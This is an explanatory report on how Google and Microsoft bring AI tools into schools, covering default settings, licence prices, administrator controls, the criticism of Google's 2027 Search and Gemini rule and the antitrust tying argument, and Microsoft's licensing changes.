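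Google has partnered with Khan Academy, whose Writing Coach uses Gemini to take pupils through outlining, drafting and revising an essay without writing it for them. Teachers can choose the full interactive version or one that only gives feedback. *Collaborating with Khan Academy to build the best AI tools for learners* (Gomes, 2026) described it as available in the United States for grades 7 to 12, with a trial version for grades 5 and 6. A Reading Coach, planned for later that year, would question pupils about a text as they read and report each pupil's progress to the teacher.

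Sal Khan, who runs Khan Academy, explained the partnership by saying that district leaders struggle to help middle and high school students who have fallen behind, especially in reading and language arts, according to Bellwether. Google gains users for its models, but perhaps not many loyal ones, because a twelve-year-old who likes Writing Coach may think of it as Khan Academy's and not know that it uses Gemini.

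The new link between NotebookLM and Gemini also lets students and teachers turn documents they choose into presentations, images or simple web applications. According to Google's *Launch Guide* (2026) for Bett, the link was available in every edition, but some of NotebookLM's own features, such as turning sources into infographics, were still only for adults. Google changed NotebookLM's name to Gemini Notebook in the summer of 2026.

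Google introduced "study notebooks" at a conference in June. A student first takes a quiz to find gaps in their knowledge, and Gemini then builds a series of short lessons to fill them. The feature came first to personal accounts on desktop computers, with school accounts to follow, according to Google's *Launch Guide* (2026) for the conference. The notebook also records the student's progress, which makes it harder to switch to another assistant.

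### From class material to flashcards

By August 2026 pupils could start from their schoolwork in Classroom and never had to upload a document. Google (2026) described the steps in an update for administrators. Suppose an eighth grader has a biology test on cells, and the teacher has posted a worksheet and some reading in Classroom:

1. The pupil opens the Gemini tab in Classroom and clicks a suggested prompt, such as one for making flashcards.
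2. A box appears in which the pupil selects the biology class and the cells assignment.
3. Classroom adds the assignment's title, the teacher's instructions and the class materials to the prompt.
4. Gemini uses all of this to produce flashcards on cells, which the pupil can study or ask questions about.

The pupil could also ask for a practice quiz, or send the same materials to Gemini Notebook to get a study guide or a podcast-style audio summary. The new Classroom homepage also has a shortcut, a "Learn with Gemini" button that appears when pupils move the cursor over an assignment that is due soon.

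A pupil could get similar flashcards from ChatGPT or Claude, but would have to find the worksheet, upload it and explain the assignment. Google removes that work because it already stores the materials. A rival can't match this advantage just by releasing a better model.

The quality of the flashcards depends on what the teacher has posted, so an outdated worksheet or a missing reading makes them worse. Google warns that Gemini can make mistakes and tells users to review what it produces, which is difficult for a pupil who is still learning the subject.

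### What is free and what costs extra

Most of what a pupil would use is free. Google charges mainly for AI inside its office programs, for higher usage limits and for extra teaching tools. The table gives Google's list prices, before discounts.

| Edition or add-on | List price | Main AI features |
|---|---|---|
| Education Fundamentals | Free | Gemini app, Gemini in Classroom, practice tests, standard access to Gemini Notebook |
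| Education Plus | $6 per user per year | Also Gemini in Docs, Slides, Forms and Vids for adults; draft feedback on students' writing |
| Teaching and Learning add-on | $60 per user per year | Much the same AI features as Education Plus |
| Google AI Pro for Education | $20 per user per month on an annual plan, $24 on a flexible one | Highest limits; more AI in Sheets; audio summaries of PDFs |

Google's *Compare Education editions* lists a per-user fee for another edition, Education Standard, but that edition has the same AI limits as the free one.

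A district that buys Education Plus has to buy it for everyone, at $6 per person a year. Under Google's old rules, a district with 10,000 students and 1,000 active staff would have paid $5 for each student and got its staff licences free, for a total of $50,000 a year. For renewals from February 2026, it would pay for all 11,000 people, or $66,000 a year, which is 32% more, although some districts can get a discount in the first year. Google AI Pro for the 1,000 staff alone would cost $240,000 a year.

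Google sometimes lets customers use a new feature heavily before it enforces limits. It did this with AI-made presentations in Slides until 1 September 2026. Teachers can come to rely on a feature during that time, and the district then has to decide whether to pay for more use. Paid subscriptions also renew automatically for another year unless the district opts out in time.

These prices fit the idea that Google earns money from schools through their staff, at least for now. Pupils in a district that stays on the free edition can use Gemini every day without bringing Google any subscription income.

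A school account costs a student's family nothing, but Google has a chance to sell to students when they graduate and move their work to a personal account. In 2026 the company added photos to what they can transfer, and the new account needs enough storage to hold everything. A picture Google published of the transfer page shows a banner offering a paid Google AI plan to anyone who needs more space.

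### What an administrator can see and switch off

Administrators have separate switches for the Gemini app, Gemini Notebook and Gemini in Classroom. A pupil can see the Gemini tab's study tools only if the Classroom switch and at least one of the other two are on. Administrators can set the switches for particular groups of accounts. For example, Google tells administrators who want to keep Gemini in Classroom away from everyone under 18 to put those users in a separate group and turn it off there.

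Administrators have less control over individual features. Practice tests appear automatically for anyone who has the Gemini app, whatever their age. When Google gave pupils under 18 NotebookLM's Video Overviews, which turn documents into narrated videos, it told administrators that they could not control the feature separately. A district that likes NotebookLM's study guides but not its videos therefore has to accept both or neither.

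When Google let younger users create images with Gemini, it warned that its filters "aren't perfect" and asked schools to grant access according to pupils' ages.

Administrators can also read what pupils write to Gemini. Google Vault, the company's tool for keeping and searching records, lets them search Gemini conversations across a district, decide how long to keep them and export the results. Pupils can start a "temporary chat" that does not appear in their history, but administrators can still find it in Vault. Administrators also get reports on how much people use Gemini.

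Few districts have the staff to do much of this. In CoSN's survey, 78% of districts with fewer than 1,750 students had only one to three full-time technology workers, who also look after the network, laptops and other technology. They could search Vault after a complaint, but they are unlikely to read hundreds of students' conversations or review the settings whenever Google adds a feature.

### Training for teachers

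For several years, Google has trained teachers to use AI. Google's *6 ways we supported learning and education in 2024* lists two early programmes, Generative AI for Educators and Gemini Academy. Its largest plan is the Google AI Educator Series, which it runs with the education organisation ISTE+ASCD. Mennuti said the aim was to make the training available to all six million educators in the United States.

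Schools want help training teachers to use AI. Just over half of the technology leaders in CoSN's survey were very concerned that teachers lacked training in using AI for instruction, and 70% of districts had or planned such training, up from 51% a year earlier. Google benefits too, because free courses address the Plymouth High School principal's objection that teachers had no training in Gemini.

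Google also supports lessons about AI in general. Experience AI, which Google DeepMind developed with the Raspberry Pi Foundation, a computing education charity, teaches students how AI works and how to think critically about it. Google says the programme has reached more than two million students and that 95% of educators agreed it had increased their students' knowledge. The 95% figure reflects educators' opinions, which are weaker evidence than a test of what the students learned.

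### Practice tests in India

In India, Google has used entrance exams to reach students directly. On 28 January 2026, a week after releasing its SAT practice tests, it announced practice tests for JEE Main, a national entrance exam for engineering colleges (*New AI Tools to Support India's Next Generation*, 2026). Two Indian education companies, PhysicsWallah and Careers360, supplied the material. Google extended the tests to Workspace accounts a week later (*Prepare for the JEE Main with practice tests in Gemini*, 2026) and added India's medical entrance exam in April (*Prepare for the NEET UG with practice tests in Gemini*, 2026).

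Students can take the JEE tests on a personal account, so Google does not need a contract with their school. The tests were available only in English at launch. Google's charitable arm also gave nearly $10 million to Wadhwani AI for its work in education, according to Outlook Business' *Google Commits $10Mn to Wadhwani AI Education*.

In Northern Ireland, Google has worked through teachers instead. It says teachers there have saved up to ten hours a week. Ten hours is the maximum, so the typical saving could be much smaller.

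## Google's default settings and the link between AI and Search

Google decides whether a new feature is on or off when it first reaches school accounts, and many districts leave it that way. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) measured the effect of defaults at a large American company. Employees used to have to sign up for its retirement savings plan, but the company began enrolling new staff unless they declined. About 49% of those hired shortly before the change took part, compared with 86% of those hired after it. Many of the new savers also kept the contribution rate and fund that the company had picked, which few earlier employees had chosen.

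In a more recent experiment, *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025) found that making Google users choose a search engine raised the share of Microsoft's Bing by only 1.1 percentage points. But when the researchers changed the default from Google to Bing, many users never switched back, which the researchers attributed to inattention.

School defaults have a wider effect because pupils can't change them. If an administrator does nothing, the setting stays in place for every child in the district.

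### The court ruling on Google's search defaults

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, of the federal district court in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search, in a case that centred on its default settings. Google paid companies such as Apple and Samsung to make its search engine the default on their phones and browsers. These payments came to $26.3 billion in 2021, and about half of all US searches went through those defaults. On Microsoft's Edge browser, where Bing is the default, Bing had about 80% of searches, far above its share elsewhere. Some people presumably use Edge because they like Microsoft's products, so the default does not explain the whole difference.

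In September 2025 Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but he barred it from making exclusive contracts to distribute Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app, and ordered it to share some search data with rivals. Google may still pay to be the default, but that December Mehta limited those deals to one year. Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department appealed in February.

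Mehta's order concerns device makers, browser developers and phone carriers. It leaves Google free to choose the default settings in a school's control panel.

### The August 2026 switch-on

On 4 August 2026 Google told administrators that the Gemini tab in Classroom would be on by default for pupils of all ages who already had the Gemini app or Gemini Notebook. The change would start on 10 August on the web and a week later on mobile devices.

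Google did this by extending an existing switch to children. Gemini in Classroom already had its own switch, which was on by default but applied only to users aged 18 and over, according to an earlier version of Google's *Manage access to Gemini in Classroom*. School administrators had little reason to turn it off for children, since it had no effect on users under 18. From 10 August, the switch gave children the tab unless an administrator had already turned it off for students.

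The affected districts had therefore agreed to let pupils use Google's AI, but not inside the software pupils opened every day to see their homework. For example, a district might have allowed the Gemini app for a single high school course, and its pupils then found Gemini in that software as well.

Google said in its defence that it had announced the plan in June. Mennuti's post of 25 June describes AI activities led by teachers and does not mention opening the Gemini tab to pupils under 18, so Google may have meant a less widely known post. The August notice gave administrators six days, while many were preparing for the start of school.

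Several administrators told the New York Times they learned of the change only after it happened, according to Torney. Michael Martin, the Ohio principal whose school had Gemini turned off, heard about it from a news story, Jiang reported. Justin Reich of MIT objected that schools now have to manage new technology "whenever the tech industry decides we have to deal with it."

Google had planned a broader change a year earlier. LHRIC's *Google Workspace for K-12*, guidance from a regional technology centre in New York State, warned schools that Google would turn on the Gemini app and NotebookLM for existing customers unless they opted out by 1 August 2025. The two tools would stay off for any group of users whose administrator had specifically turned them off. Torney says Google did not go through with the plan. The 2026 change was narrower because it left out districts that had never given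 students Gemini.

Torney also describes a new setting called "Personalized Recommendations and Search Services History", which uses saved activity and location data. Google was adding it to all accounts, including those of pupils under 18, and users who didn't want it had to opt out.

### What under-18s could use before August

News reports differed on how much changed in August. According to the Associated Press story that ABC News carried on 3 November, Google had previously allowed only students aged 18 or older to use Gemini. Jiang wrote much the same but added that some K–12 students already had limited access.

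Google's notices show that the age limit of 18 applied to the Gemini tab in Classroom, not to the Gemini app, which Google had opened to all ages in June 2025. Google kept the limit when it extended Gemini in Classroom to every edition of its school software later that month (Google, 2025).

| From | Gemini app on school accounts | Gemini tab in Classroom |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | US students aged 13 and over, if an administrator turned it on | Closed to under-18s |
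| June 2025 | All ages, if an administrator allowed it | Closed to under-18s |
| 10 August 2026 | All ages, if an administrator allowed it | All ages, on by default where students already had the app or Gemini Notebook |
| 2027 (planned) | Off until an administrator turns it on | Off until an administrator turns it on |

By August 2026, a fourteen-year-old in a district that had allowed the Gemini app could have been using it at school for about two years, and a nine-year-old for about one. In December 2025, Google also let school users of all ages create images with the app (Google, 2025).

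Data Phoenix's *Google is enabling Gemini access to teens* reported that teen access to Gemini was at first off by default. For most of this period, then, a pupil could use Gemini only if someone in the district had decided to allow it. The August change reversed that default for the Classroom tab.

### Google changes the default

The criticism soon reached Congress. *Hawley, Blumenthal Press Google on AI Risks in Schools* (Keith, 2026) reported on 28 October that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were questioning Google about the risks of AI in schools. They asked the company to explain its research.

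Six days later, Google announced the new default, which will keep Search and the Gemini products off for K–12 pupils until an administrator turns them on. The change is expected in early 2027. According to Schwartz, Google said it had listened to schools, teachers, researchers and policymakers, and promised more details before the change.

Critics of the August change had asked Google to turn Gemini off by default, but not Search. Meltzer (2026), in *Google promises to stop doing students’ homework for them*, reports that Chris Phillips, who runs Google's education business, said AI is deeply integrated into Search and cannot simply be turned off. He said a school that "simply wants AI off" can choose not to have Search at all.

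The new rule will also change what happens when Search is off. Administrators could already turn off a service called Search and Assistant, but Google's *Turn Search and Assistant on or off for users* explains that this only stopped Search from using a pupil's account. The pupil could still search as if signed out and got AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above the results. Under the new rule, a pupil whose administrator leaves Search off will not be able to use Google Search on the school account, so leaving it off still won't give schools Search without AI.

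Including Search also makes the setting harder for districts to ignore. If Gemini alone were off by default, pupils in districts that did nothing would simply not have access to it. With Search off too, those pupils will lose a tool they use every day, and teachers will probably complain within hours. Almost every district will therefore have to make a choice, and the search engine experiment suggests that most will choose Google. Eisha Buch of Common Sense Media called the rule a "choice that isn't really a choice" and told Meltzer that the likelihood of schools avoiding Google Search was "really slim to none".

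### Guided Learning in Search

Google is responding to the worry about homework by putting Guided Learning, its step-by-step teaching mode, into Search. Google says students who paste in a complex physics problem or ask for help writing a book report will see prompts that help them work through the task without going straight to the answer. It planned to start testing this in selected US schools in November and expand over the following months.

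Kevin McKee, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, explained the reasoning to Meltzer. Developers normally train AI models to do work for the user, he said, but students have to do the work themselves to learn.

Meltzer reported that Guided Learning will replace AI Overviews when pupils search on school accounts. Google describes the change more narrowly, saying the step-by-step help appears when its systems detect that a student wants "certain types of homework help". How often pupils see it will depend largely on how well those systems identify homework. A pasted physics problem is easy to spot, but a pupil who types "causes of the Civil War" could be finishing an essay or just curious about history.

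According to Meltzer, Google has also said that Gemini will run in Guided Learning mode when a school turns it on. That will help only if pupils cannot easily leave the mode, but Torney's institute found in January that they could, and that Gemini would then write a whole essay.

### What a district can choose

Suppose a district already uses Google accounts and Chromebooks. When the rule takes effect, its administrator will have roughly five options.

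| The district's choice | What a pupil sees on a school account |
|---|---|
| Leave everything off | No Google Search and no Gemini; another search engine if the district allows one |
| Turn on Search only | Google Search with its built-in AI, including step-by-step help for some homework |
| Turn on Search and Gemini Notebook | The same, plus study tools based on chosen documents |
| Turn on everything | Search with AI, the Gemini app in Guided Learning mode, Gemini Notebook and the Gemini tab in Classroom |
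| Turn on Search and block its AI summaries by other means | Ordinary search results, for as long as the block works |

A district that leaves everything off still has Gmail, Docs and the rest of Classroom, because Google's announcement covers only the four products. Pupils can still research online with another search engine. Ross (2026) points out in *How Will Google's New AI Search Policy Affect Schools?* that the district would first have to check that engine's AI features, its privacy practices and whether it works with the school's systems. Bing and DuckDuckGo both show AI answers, for example, though DuckDuckGo lets users turn them off.

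In the Associated Press story, Josh Golin of the advocacy group Fairplay urged schools to take this option, giving up Google Search and using the opportunity to teach pupils "more substantive research beyond search and click".

Turning on Search alone will probably be the most popular choice among districts wary of chatbots, because it keeps pupils' usual search engine and leaves Gemini off. However, Radar Digital reported in *Google will block Search in schools that refuse AI* (2026) that neither of Search's two modes will remove AI completely.

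If the new switches can be set separately for different groups of accounts, as the existing ones can, a district could leave everything off in elementary school, turn on Search in sixth grade and add Gemini in high school. Elementary school students would then have no Google Search, which some teachers might prefer.

### How Los Angeles blocked AI Overviews

In November, officials at Los Angeles Unified, the country's second-largest school district, "quietly disabled" AI Overviews in Google searches on school-issued devices, according to ABC News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026). The district had already turned off AI Mode, a version of Search that works like a chatbot, on students' devices at the start of the school year. Teachers and other staff kept their access.

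Torney had written a few months earlier that nobody, including administrators, could turn off the AI in Google Search. Google does not provide a switch for AI Overviews, but a district that manages its own laptops can, for example, set the browser to open Google's "Web" results, which show only links, or use filtering software to hide the summary. ABC News did not report which method Los Angeles used.

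Blocks like these work only on devices the district controls, so a pupil who searches on a phone still gets the summary. Someone also has to maintain them, because Google can change the layout of its results page at any time. Meltzer described the methods schools had used to turn off AI Mode as "challenging technical workarounds". A large district can probably manage such workarounds, but one with a single technician may not be able to.

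Jack Kelanic, the Los Angeles school district's chief information officer, told a school board committee that he saw Google's November changes as "a deeper embedding of AI into the education suite". The audience applauded when he added that the district was not bound to Google's products. The district had paused younger students' use of generative AI in September, so AI summaries in ordinary searches were a gap in its policy.

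### The argument that Google is tying AI to Search

Tying means supplying one product only to customers who also take another. It can break US antitrust law when the supplier has so much power over the first product that customers have little choice. Google's critics think its November rule fits this description because schools need Search and have to accept AI to get it.

Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission until January 2025, wrote on the day of the announcement that Google was "using its search monopoly to coerce schools into adopting AI".

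On 1 December, nearly 40 members of Congress, led by Democrats Becca Balint, Greg Casar and Pramila Jayapal, asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate Google, according to *Dem Lawmakers Accuse Google of Strong-Arming Schools and Demand a Federal Investigation* (Charles, 2026). They asked the Justice Department to examine whether Google was using its search monopoly to entrench its AI products and to protect that monopoly from competitors. They asked the FTC to look into unfair or deceptive practices and pupils' privacy.

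The lawmakers also wrote that Google appeared to be forcing its way past "the many other competitors offering AI tutoring and educational support programs", ABC News reported.

Google gave a technical reply in the statement quoted in the headline of TechRadar's *‘Search and AI are deeply integrated’*. It also argues that the rule gives schools more choice, since they will decide on each product separately and nothing will be on until they do. In July, Google called the AI features in Search "an incredibly useful way for kids and teens to learn", according to PBS News' *Google's AI search features pose unacceptable risk to children, new report finds*.

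The technical claim is true of ranking. Google has used machine learning to rank search results for about a decade, and Search would be much worse without it. But schools are asking Google to remove only the AI-written answers, which it can evidently do. Google tells administrators that AI Overviews are available to under-18 school users "in some countries and territories", so pupils elsewhere already get Search without them. Google's stronger argument is that it thinks the version with AI is the better product and does not want to maintain another one for schools.

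The claim about choice is also partly right. Districts will be able to refuse Gemini, which many did not feel they could do in August. But many also want Search without AI-written answers, and they will not get that.

### What a tying case would have to show

Someone who sued Google for unlawful tying would first have to show that Search and its AI features are separate products. Under the usual test, which the Supreme Court set out in *Jefferson Parish Hospital v. Hyde* (1984), two products are separate if enough customers want to buy the first without the second. Los Angeles's block is good evidence of such demand. Google could answer that a summary at the top of a results page is an improvement to Search, like a map or a spelling correction.

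Critics must next show that Google has power over Search and that schools cannot practically avoid the condition. Mehta's 2024 ruling supports the first point, unless the appeal overturns it. The second is harder to show because rival search engines are free and a district can switch every managed laptop to one of them. If many districts switch in 2027, Google can cite them as proof that it did not force anyone. Critics will see proof of Google's power if almost none switch, though Google could say that schools prefer its search engine.

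A court would also ask what Google ties to Search. Google has said that schools can have Search and keep Gemini off, so the case would be about AI Overviews and Guided Learning within Search, which is narrower than the phrase "adopting AI" suggests.

The hardest part is showing harm to competition when the second product is free. Usually the customer pays for something unwanted or pays too much for it, but here a school pays nothing extra. A case is still possible, since Google Search is also free to use and Mehta found that Google had a monopoly. But the harm would have to be something other than a higher price, such as fewer rivals, worse products or weaker privacy.

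The Supreme Court also said in *Jefferson Parish* that when a customer has to take something they would not have bought from anyone, competition does not suffer, because no rival loses a sale. This is a problem for many of Google's critics. A school that wants no AI at all is in this position, so it may have a strong complaint about education or safety, but it is a poor example of an antitrust injury.

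A better example would be a district that was ready to pay another company for an AI tutor but decided not to because Google's Guided Learning came with Search. The lawsuit would need many such districts, and evidence that the lost sales made rivals less able to compete. CoSN's finding that fewer districts now use a separate general-purpose AI tool for teachers is consistent with this, but it is weak evidence. Those tools are for teachers rather than students, the software that replaced them may be Microsoft's, and districts may have switched because they liked it more.

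The closest precedent also involved a free product, the Internet Explorer browser, which Microsoft built into Windows in the 1990s. This hurt the rival browser Netscape. In 2001 a federal appeals court in Washington declined to treat the bundling as automatically illegal tying. It held that when a company adds features to software like Windows, a court must weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. The Justice Department dropped the tying claim later that year.

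The government still won part of that case. The same court agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, in part by leaving Internet Explorer out of the tool that users needed to remove programs. The lawmakers raise a similar possibility in their letter, asking whether Google is protecting its search monopoly. Assistants such as ChatGPT compete with Search because people can ask them questions they would once have typed into Google. If pupils get their AI answers inside Search, they may have less reason to try a rival. This argument doesn't depend on schools having paid for anything, but it does require evidence that what happens on school accounts noticeably affects Google's hold on search as a whole, which nobody has yet published.

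The FTC can also act against unfair or deceptive practices without proving a monopoly. Such a case would concern what Google told schools and what its products do with children's data.

### Requests to change the rule

Most of the pressure on Google so far has come through letters. On 9 November Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, wrote to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet. He said the rule put schools in an "impossible position", according to CBS News' *Google faces mounting backlash for controversial AI school policy* (2026). He urged Google to let schools turn off AI on pupils' accounts while keeping Search. EconoTimes' *Markey Asks Alphabet to Keep Google Search Separate From School AI Controls* (2026) reported that he also asked Google for studies of how safe the AI features are and how they affect students' mental health.

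Balint, Casar and Jayapal made the same main request in their own letter to Pichai on 1 December. They also asked what data Google's education tools collect and how the company protects pupils from cognitive decline, emotional dependence and poorer schoolwork. According to Charles, New York City Council member Shekar Krishnan announced the same day that he and the council's speaker, Julie Menin, had written to Google and that the council would hold an oversight hearing.

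None of these letters obliges Google to change the rule. The parents' class action, also filed on 1 December, goes further by asking a court to make Google remove Gemini from its education products. In response to the lawsuit, Google told the Associated Press that it gives schools control over the technology in their classrooms and would review the claims. It did not offer schools a version of Search without AI, and the November plan was still in place on 2 December.

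## Microsoft: Copilot, school licences and free training

Microsoft keeps Copilot off in pupils' school accounts until an administrator turns it on, a rule Google plans to adopt in 2027. Like Google, Microsoft reaches schools mainly through software they already have. Microsoft 365 Education includes Word, Excel and PowerPoint, and also Teams, which schools use for messages, video meetings and classwork. According to Educators Technology's teacher guide *Microsoft Copilot for Education* (2026), AI features now appear inside these programs, often without a new login or subscription.

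### Microsoft's position in American schools

Microsoft is well behind Google in American classrooms, at least in laptops. In 2016, according to Futuresource Consulting, Windows machines made up about 22% of the mobile devices shipped to US schools, well under half the Chromebook share. That figure is ten years old, but most districts still buy Chromebooks.

Laptop figures probably understate Microsoft's presence, because Word and Teams also work in a Chromebook's browser and a district can have accounts with both Google and Microsoft. Pupils might use Google Classroom while office staff use Outlook and Excel.

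Microsoft has tried to make Windows laptops cheaper for schools to run. In 2021 it introduced a licence that cost $38 per device for six years (Campus Technology, *Microsoft Offers $38, 6-Year Office 365 Pricing for Education*, 2021). The licence covered the full Office programs, Teams and online tools for managing the laptops, a feature schools also like in Chromebooks. It also included Minecraft Education, the school version of a building game that many children already play at home, and Google has no comparable game.

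### Elevate for Educators and the January 2026 tools

Microsoft's main announcement in January 2026 was Elevate for Educators, a programme that offers teachers free training, AI tools and contact with other teachers. The training uses classroom situations, such as cutting special education paperwork and teaching about AI with Minecraft, Axios reported.

Teachers who take part can earn the title of "Explorer" by filling in an application survey, and can later become an "Expert" and then a "Fellow", according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Offers AI Community for Educators with 'Elevate' Program* (2026). The higher levels bring recognition events and more chances to work with other members. Schools can also apply for awards, including a "Showcase School" title, and Microsoft (2026) took applications for the coming school year until 31 July.

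A free Microsoft credential can help a teacher's career. It also gives Microsoft a supporter inside the school. A principal who wants someone to train the staff in AI may well ask the teacher with the credential, who will probably teach them Copilot. Microsoft also helps fund a teacher academy run by the American Federation of Teachers.

Most of what Microsoft offers schools is for adults, as the table shows.

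| Product | Who uses it | What pupils get |
|---|---|---|
| Elevate for Educators | Teachers and school leaders | Nothing directly |
| Teach | Teachers | Lessons and materials that the teacher makes with it |
| Learning Zone | Teachers with a recent Windows laptop | Interactive activities to complete |
| Study and Learn Agent | Students aged 13 and over | A study companion they can question |
| Minecraft Education | Teachers and pupils | Lessons inside the game |
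| Free year of Microsoft 365 Premium and LinkedIn Premium Career | College and university students | Nothing |

Of Microsoft's offers, the one for college students looks most like an attempt to win future subscribers. It combines office software with the job-seeker's version of LinkedIn, the professional network Microsoft owns, and Microsoft describes it as support "from classroom learning to career readiness". A student who takes it in the final year will be looking for work or starting a job around the time the free year ends.

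### From a prompt to a lesson

Teach is the part of Copilot that Microsoft designed for planning lessons. For example, a seventh-grade science teacher who needs a three-week unit on ecosystems can open Teach in the Microsoft 365 Copilot app, describe the unit, and add the standards it has to meet and existing material, such as last year's reading. Teach then drafts a unit plan as a Word document, which the teacher can edit and share. Tholfsen (2026), who writes Microsoft's monthly update for teachers, announced in January that unit plans would arrive soon. He also announced lesson plans for Minecraft.

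The teacher could next turn one lesson into an activity with Learning Zone. This free app generates interactive lessons on a Copilot+ PC, a newer kind of Windows laptop with a chip that runs AI on the machine. The teacher corrects the draft, previews it, and assigns it to the class or shares it with colleagues, according to itelio's *Microsoft Learning Zone Windows app enabled by default for Education tenants*, a copy of Microsoft's notice to administrators. Pupils complete the activity without typing any prompts, and the app tracks their work.

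Learning Zone is free, but a school with only Chromebooks would have to buy its teachers new laptops to make lessons with it. It is partly a way to sell Windows machines. It also costs Microsoft less to run than a chatbot, because the teacher's laptop does the computing.

The teacher still has to check the results, since a plan can list a state standard without teaching it.

Microsoft has kept Teach at the front of its offer to schools. Microsoft (2026) put it first in the back-to-school update of 24 August.

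The full Microsoft 365 Copilot, which districts buy separately, can draw on a user's work files and works in Word, Excel and the other programs. *Microsoft News* (2025), a newsletter from the reseller Bechtle, gave the education price as $18 per user per month from December 2025, compared with $30 for businesses. A district with 1,000 staff would pay $216,000 a year at the education price, compared with $240,000 for Google AI Pro for Education on an annual plan.

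### How Copilot reaches pupils

A pupil can use Copilot on a school account only if the district has Microsoft accounts, an administrator has turned Copilot on for students, and the pupil is at least 13.

The age limit makes Copilot awkward to use in middle school, because for much of the year a seventh-grade class usually includes some children who are old enough and some who aren't. A teacher can't easily build a lesson around an assistant that half the class isn't allowed to use. Copilot therefore suits high schools and perhaps eighth grade.

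Microsoft loses business by keeping Copilot off, because some busy administrators will never turn it on and pupils can use other assistants in the meantime. In the company's own survey, reported in *Built for the complexity of education* (2026), 92% of students and education leaders, and 88% of educators, said they had used AI for school-related purposes. The 92% combines students with the people who run schools, so it does not show how many students use AI. It also covers every AI product, so it includes students who ask ChatGPT, rather than Copilot, for help with an essay.

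Microsoft is less cautious with tools for teachers. In January 2026 it turned on the Learning Zone app by default for education customers, so administrators who did not want it had to opt out. The risk is smaller than with a chatbot for children, because an adult sees each lesson before assigning it. Like Google, Microsoft sets its defaults separately for each product.

### Microsoft Classroom

On 11 November 2026 Microsoft announced Microsoft Classroom, which resembles Google Classroom in name and purpose. It will bring together assignments, grades, class notebooks and reading practice, on the web and in its own apps. Microsoft (2026) plans a preview for early 2027. Schools can keep using Teams, or connect Microsoft's tools to another company's system for managing schoolwork.

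Teachers will find Teach inside Microsoft Classroom and will be able to use the Study and Learn Agent in assignments. Pupils will see upcoming and overdue work from all their classes on one page. A version for primary schools will leave out unnecessary apps and show young children what comes next and what to bring to class.

Microsoft describes AI in its new product as "part of the experience - not a separate destination", which is much the same idea as Google's Gemini tab. But Microsoft is starting late, because Google Classroom has been in schools for more than a decade, and a district that uses it would have to retrain teachers and rebuild courses to switch.

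Microsoft Classroom will come at no extra cost with the A2, A3, A5 and A7 licence tiers. Microsoft did not list A0, the free student tier it had announced six days earlier.

### The end of the free school plan

Microsoft's basic plan for schools, Office 365 A1, has been free. It gives staff and students Teams, Outlook email, and web versions of Word, Excel and PowerPoint. On 5 November 2026 Microsoft announced that it would retire the plan. The dates below come from KBY Technologies' *Microsoft is retiring its free school plan in 2028* (2026) and from Everything ICT's *Microsoft education licensing changes* (2026), a summary by a British buying service for schools.

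- **5 November 2026:** schools can no longer get A1 directly from Microsoft's website.
- **1 May 2027:** resellers stop supplying A1. New prices also start to apply to online services under academic volume agreements, as each agreement comes up for renewal or extension.
- **1 January 2028:** A1 retires. Changes to student licences and storage begin, again at each school's next renewal, extension or new agreement.

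A school with an existing agreement can keep its current terms until the agreement ends. A school that enrols before 1 May 2027 may also keep A1 until its agreement ends, so one that signs a three-year agreement in April 2027 could keep A1 until April 2030.

A0 will replace A1 for some students and for no staff. The table compares the two with Google's free edition.

| | Office 365 A1 | Microsoft 365 A0 | Google Education Fundamentals |
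|---|---|---|---|
| Who can have it | Staff and students | Students only | Staff and students |
| Main condition | The school qualifies | All faculty have paid licences, and the student uses a Windows device | The school qualifies |
| Office programs | Web versions | Web and desktop versions | Google's Docs, Sheets and Slides |
| Email | Yes | No | Yes |
| Teams or equivalent | Teams | None | Classroom and Meet |
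| Minecraft Education | Costs extra | Yes | No |

Unlike A1, A0 gives students the full desktop programs and Minecraft. But it lacks email, Teams and SharePoint, the service that stores a school's shared files. A school that wants to keep Microsoft mailboxes for its students will need paid licences. It could instead move their email to Gmail, which Google gives qualifying schools free.

Schools that already pay Microsoft will also lose a benefit. Under the Student Use Benefit, a school that buys A3 or A5 licences for its staff has been able to give the same licence free to 40 students for each member of staff, as Microsoft explained when it ended an earlier free plan. Microsoft's *Modern Work Plan Comparison Education* (2026) still listed this in July 2026, but the benefit will end along with A1, and A0 will allow only 20 students per paid faculty licence.

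### What a district might pay

The district in the earlier Google example has 10,000 students and 1,000 staff. If everyone there now has A1 and all the staff count as faculty, the district would have to buy each staff member at least an A2 licence to qualify for A0. That would cost $12,000 a year for every dollar of the licence's monthly price. Paid licences for students, so that they could keep their mailboxes, would cost another $120,000 a year for every dollar of the monthly price.

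The limit of 20 students per licence would not be a problem, since 1,000 staff licences would allow 20,000 students, but the Windows condition might be. If all the pupils use Chromebooks, none of them qualifies for A0, however much the district spends on staff licences. Many American districts are in that position, so districts where Google is strongest will find it hardest to get the new free plan.

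Every school now gets 100 terabytes of storage for its users to share, plus 50 gigabytes for each paid A3 user or 100 for each paid A5 user. Microsoft also plans to remove the shared 100 terabytes and base the total on paid licences. If the allowance per licence stayed the same, a district with 1,000 staff on A3 would drop from 150 terabytes to 50, and a school with 50 staff on A3 would drop from 102.5 to 2.5. Either could buy more, and students' paid licences might add some.

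Everything ICT warns that the details may change before the plans take effect and that the cost will vary considerably between schools.

### Whether Microsoft gave access free and then charged for it

Microsoft is telling customers that its changes are "the most significant portfolio update to M365 Education in more than a decade", according to *Microsoft Shakes Up Its M365 Education Portfolio* (Foley, 2026). Microsoft also presents the changes as a response to what schools want. Cawley (2026) quotes that explanation in a headline, *'The next chapter is shaped by what education leaders are asking for'*, and contrasts it with the "big bills" that schools will face to keep student mailboxes.

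The explanation is believable for some of the changes. Schools may well have asked for desktop programs or a single place to manage classwork, but probably few asked to lose free email.

Foley, an analyst at Directions on Microsoft, which advises Microsoft's customers on licences, noted that A3 and A5 prices are barely changing but that Microsoft is raising the cost of its education products in other ways. Microsoft exempted education from the price rise it applied to business customers in July 2026. Four months later it announced that schools would have to pay for things they had been getting free, which can raise a district's bill without any change in the listed price.

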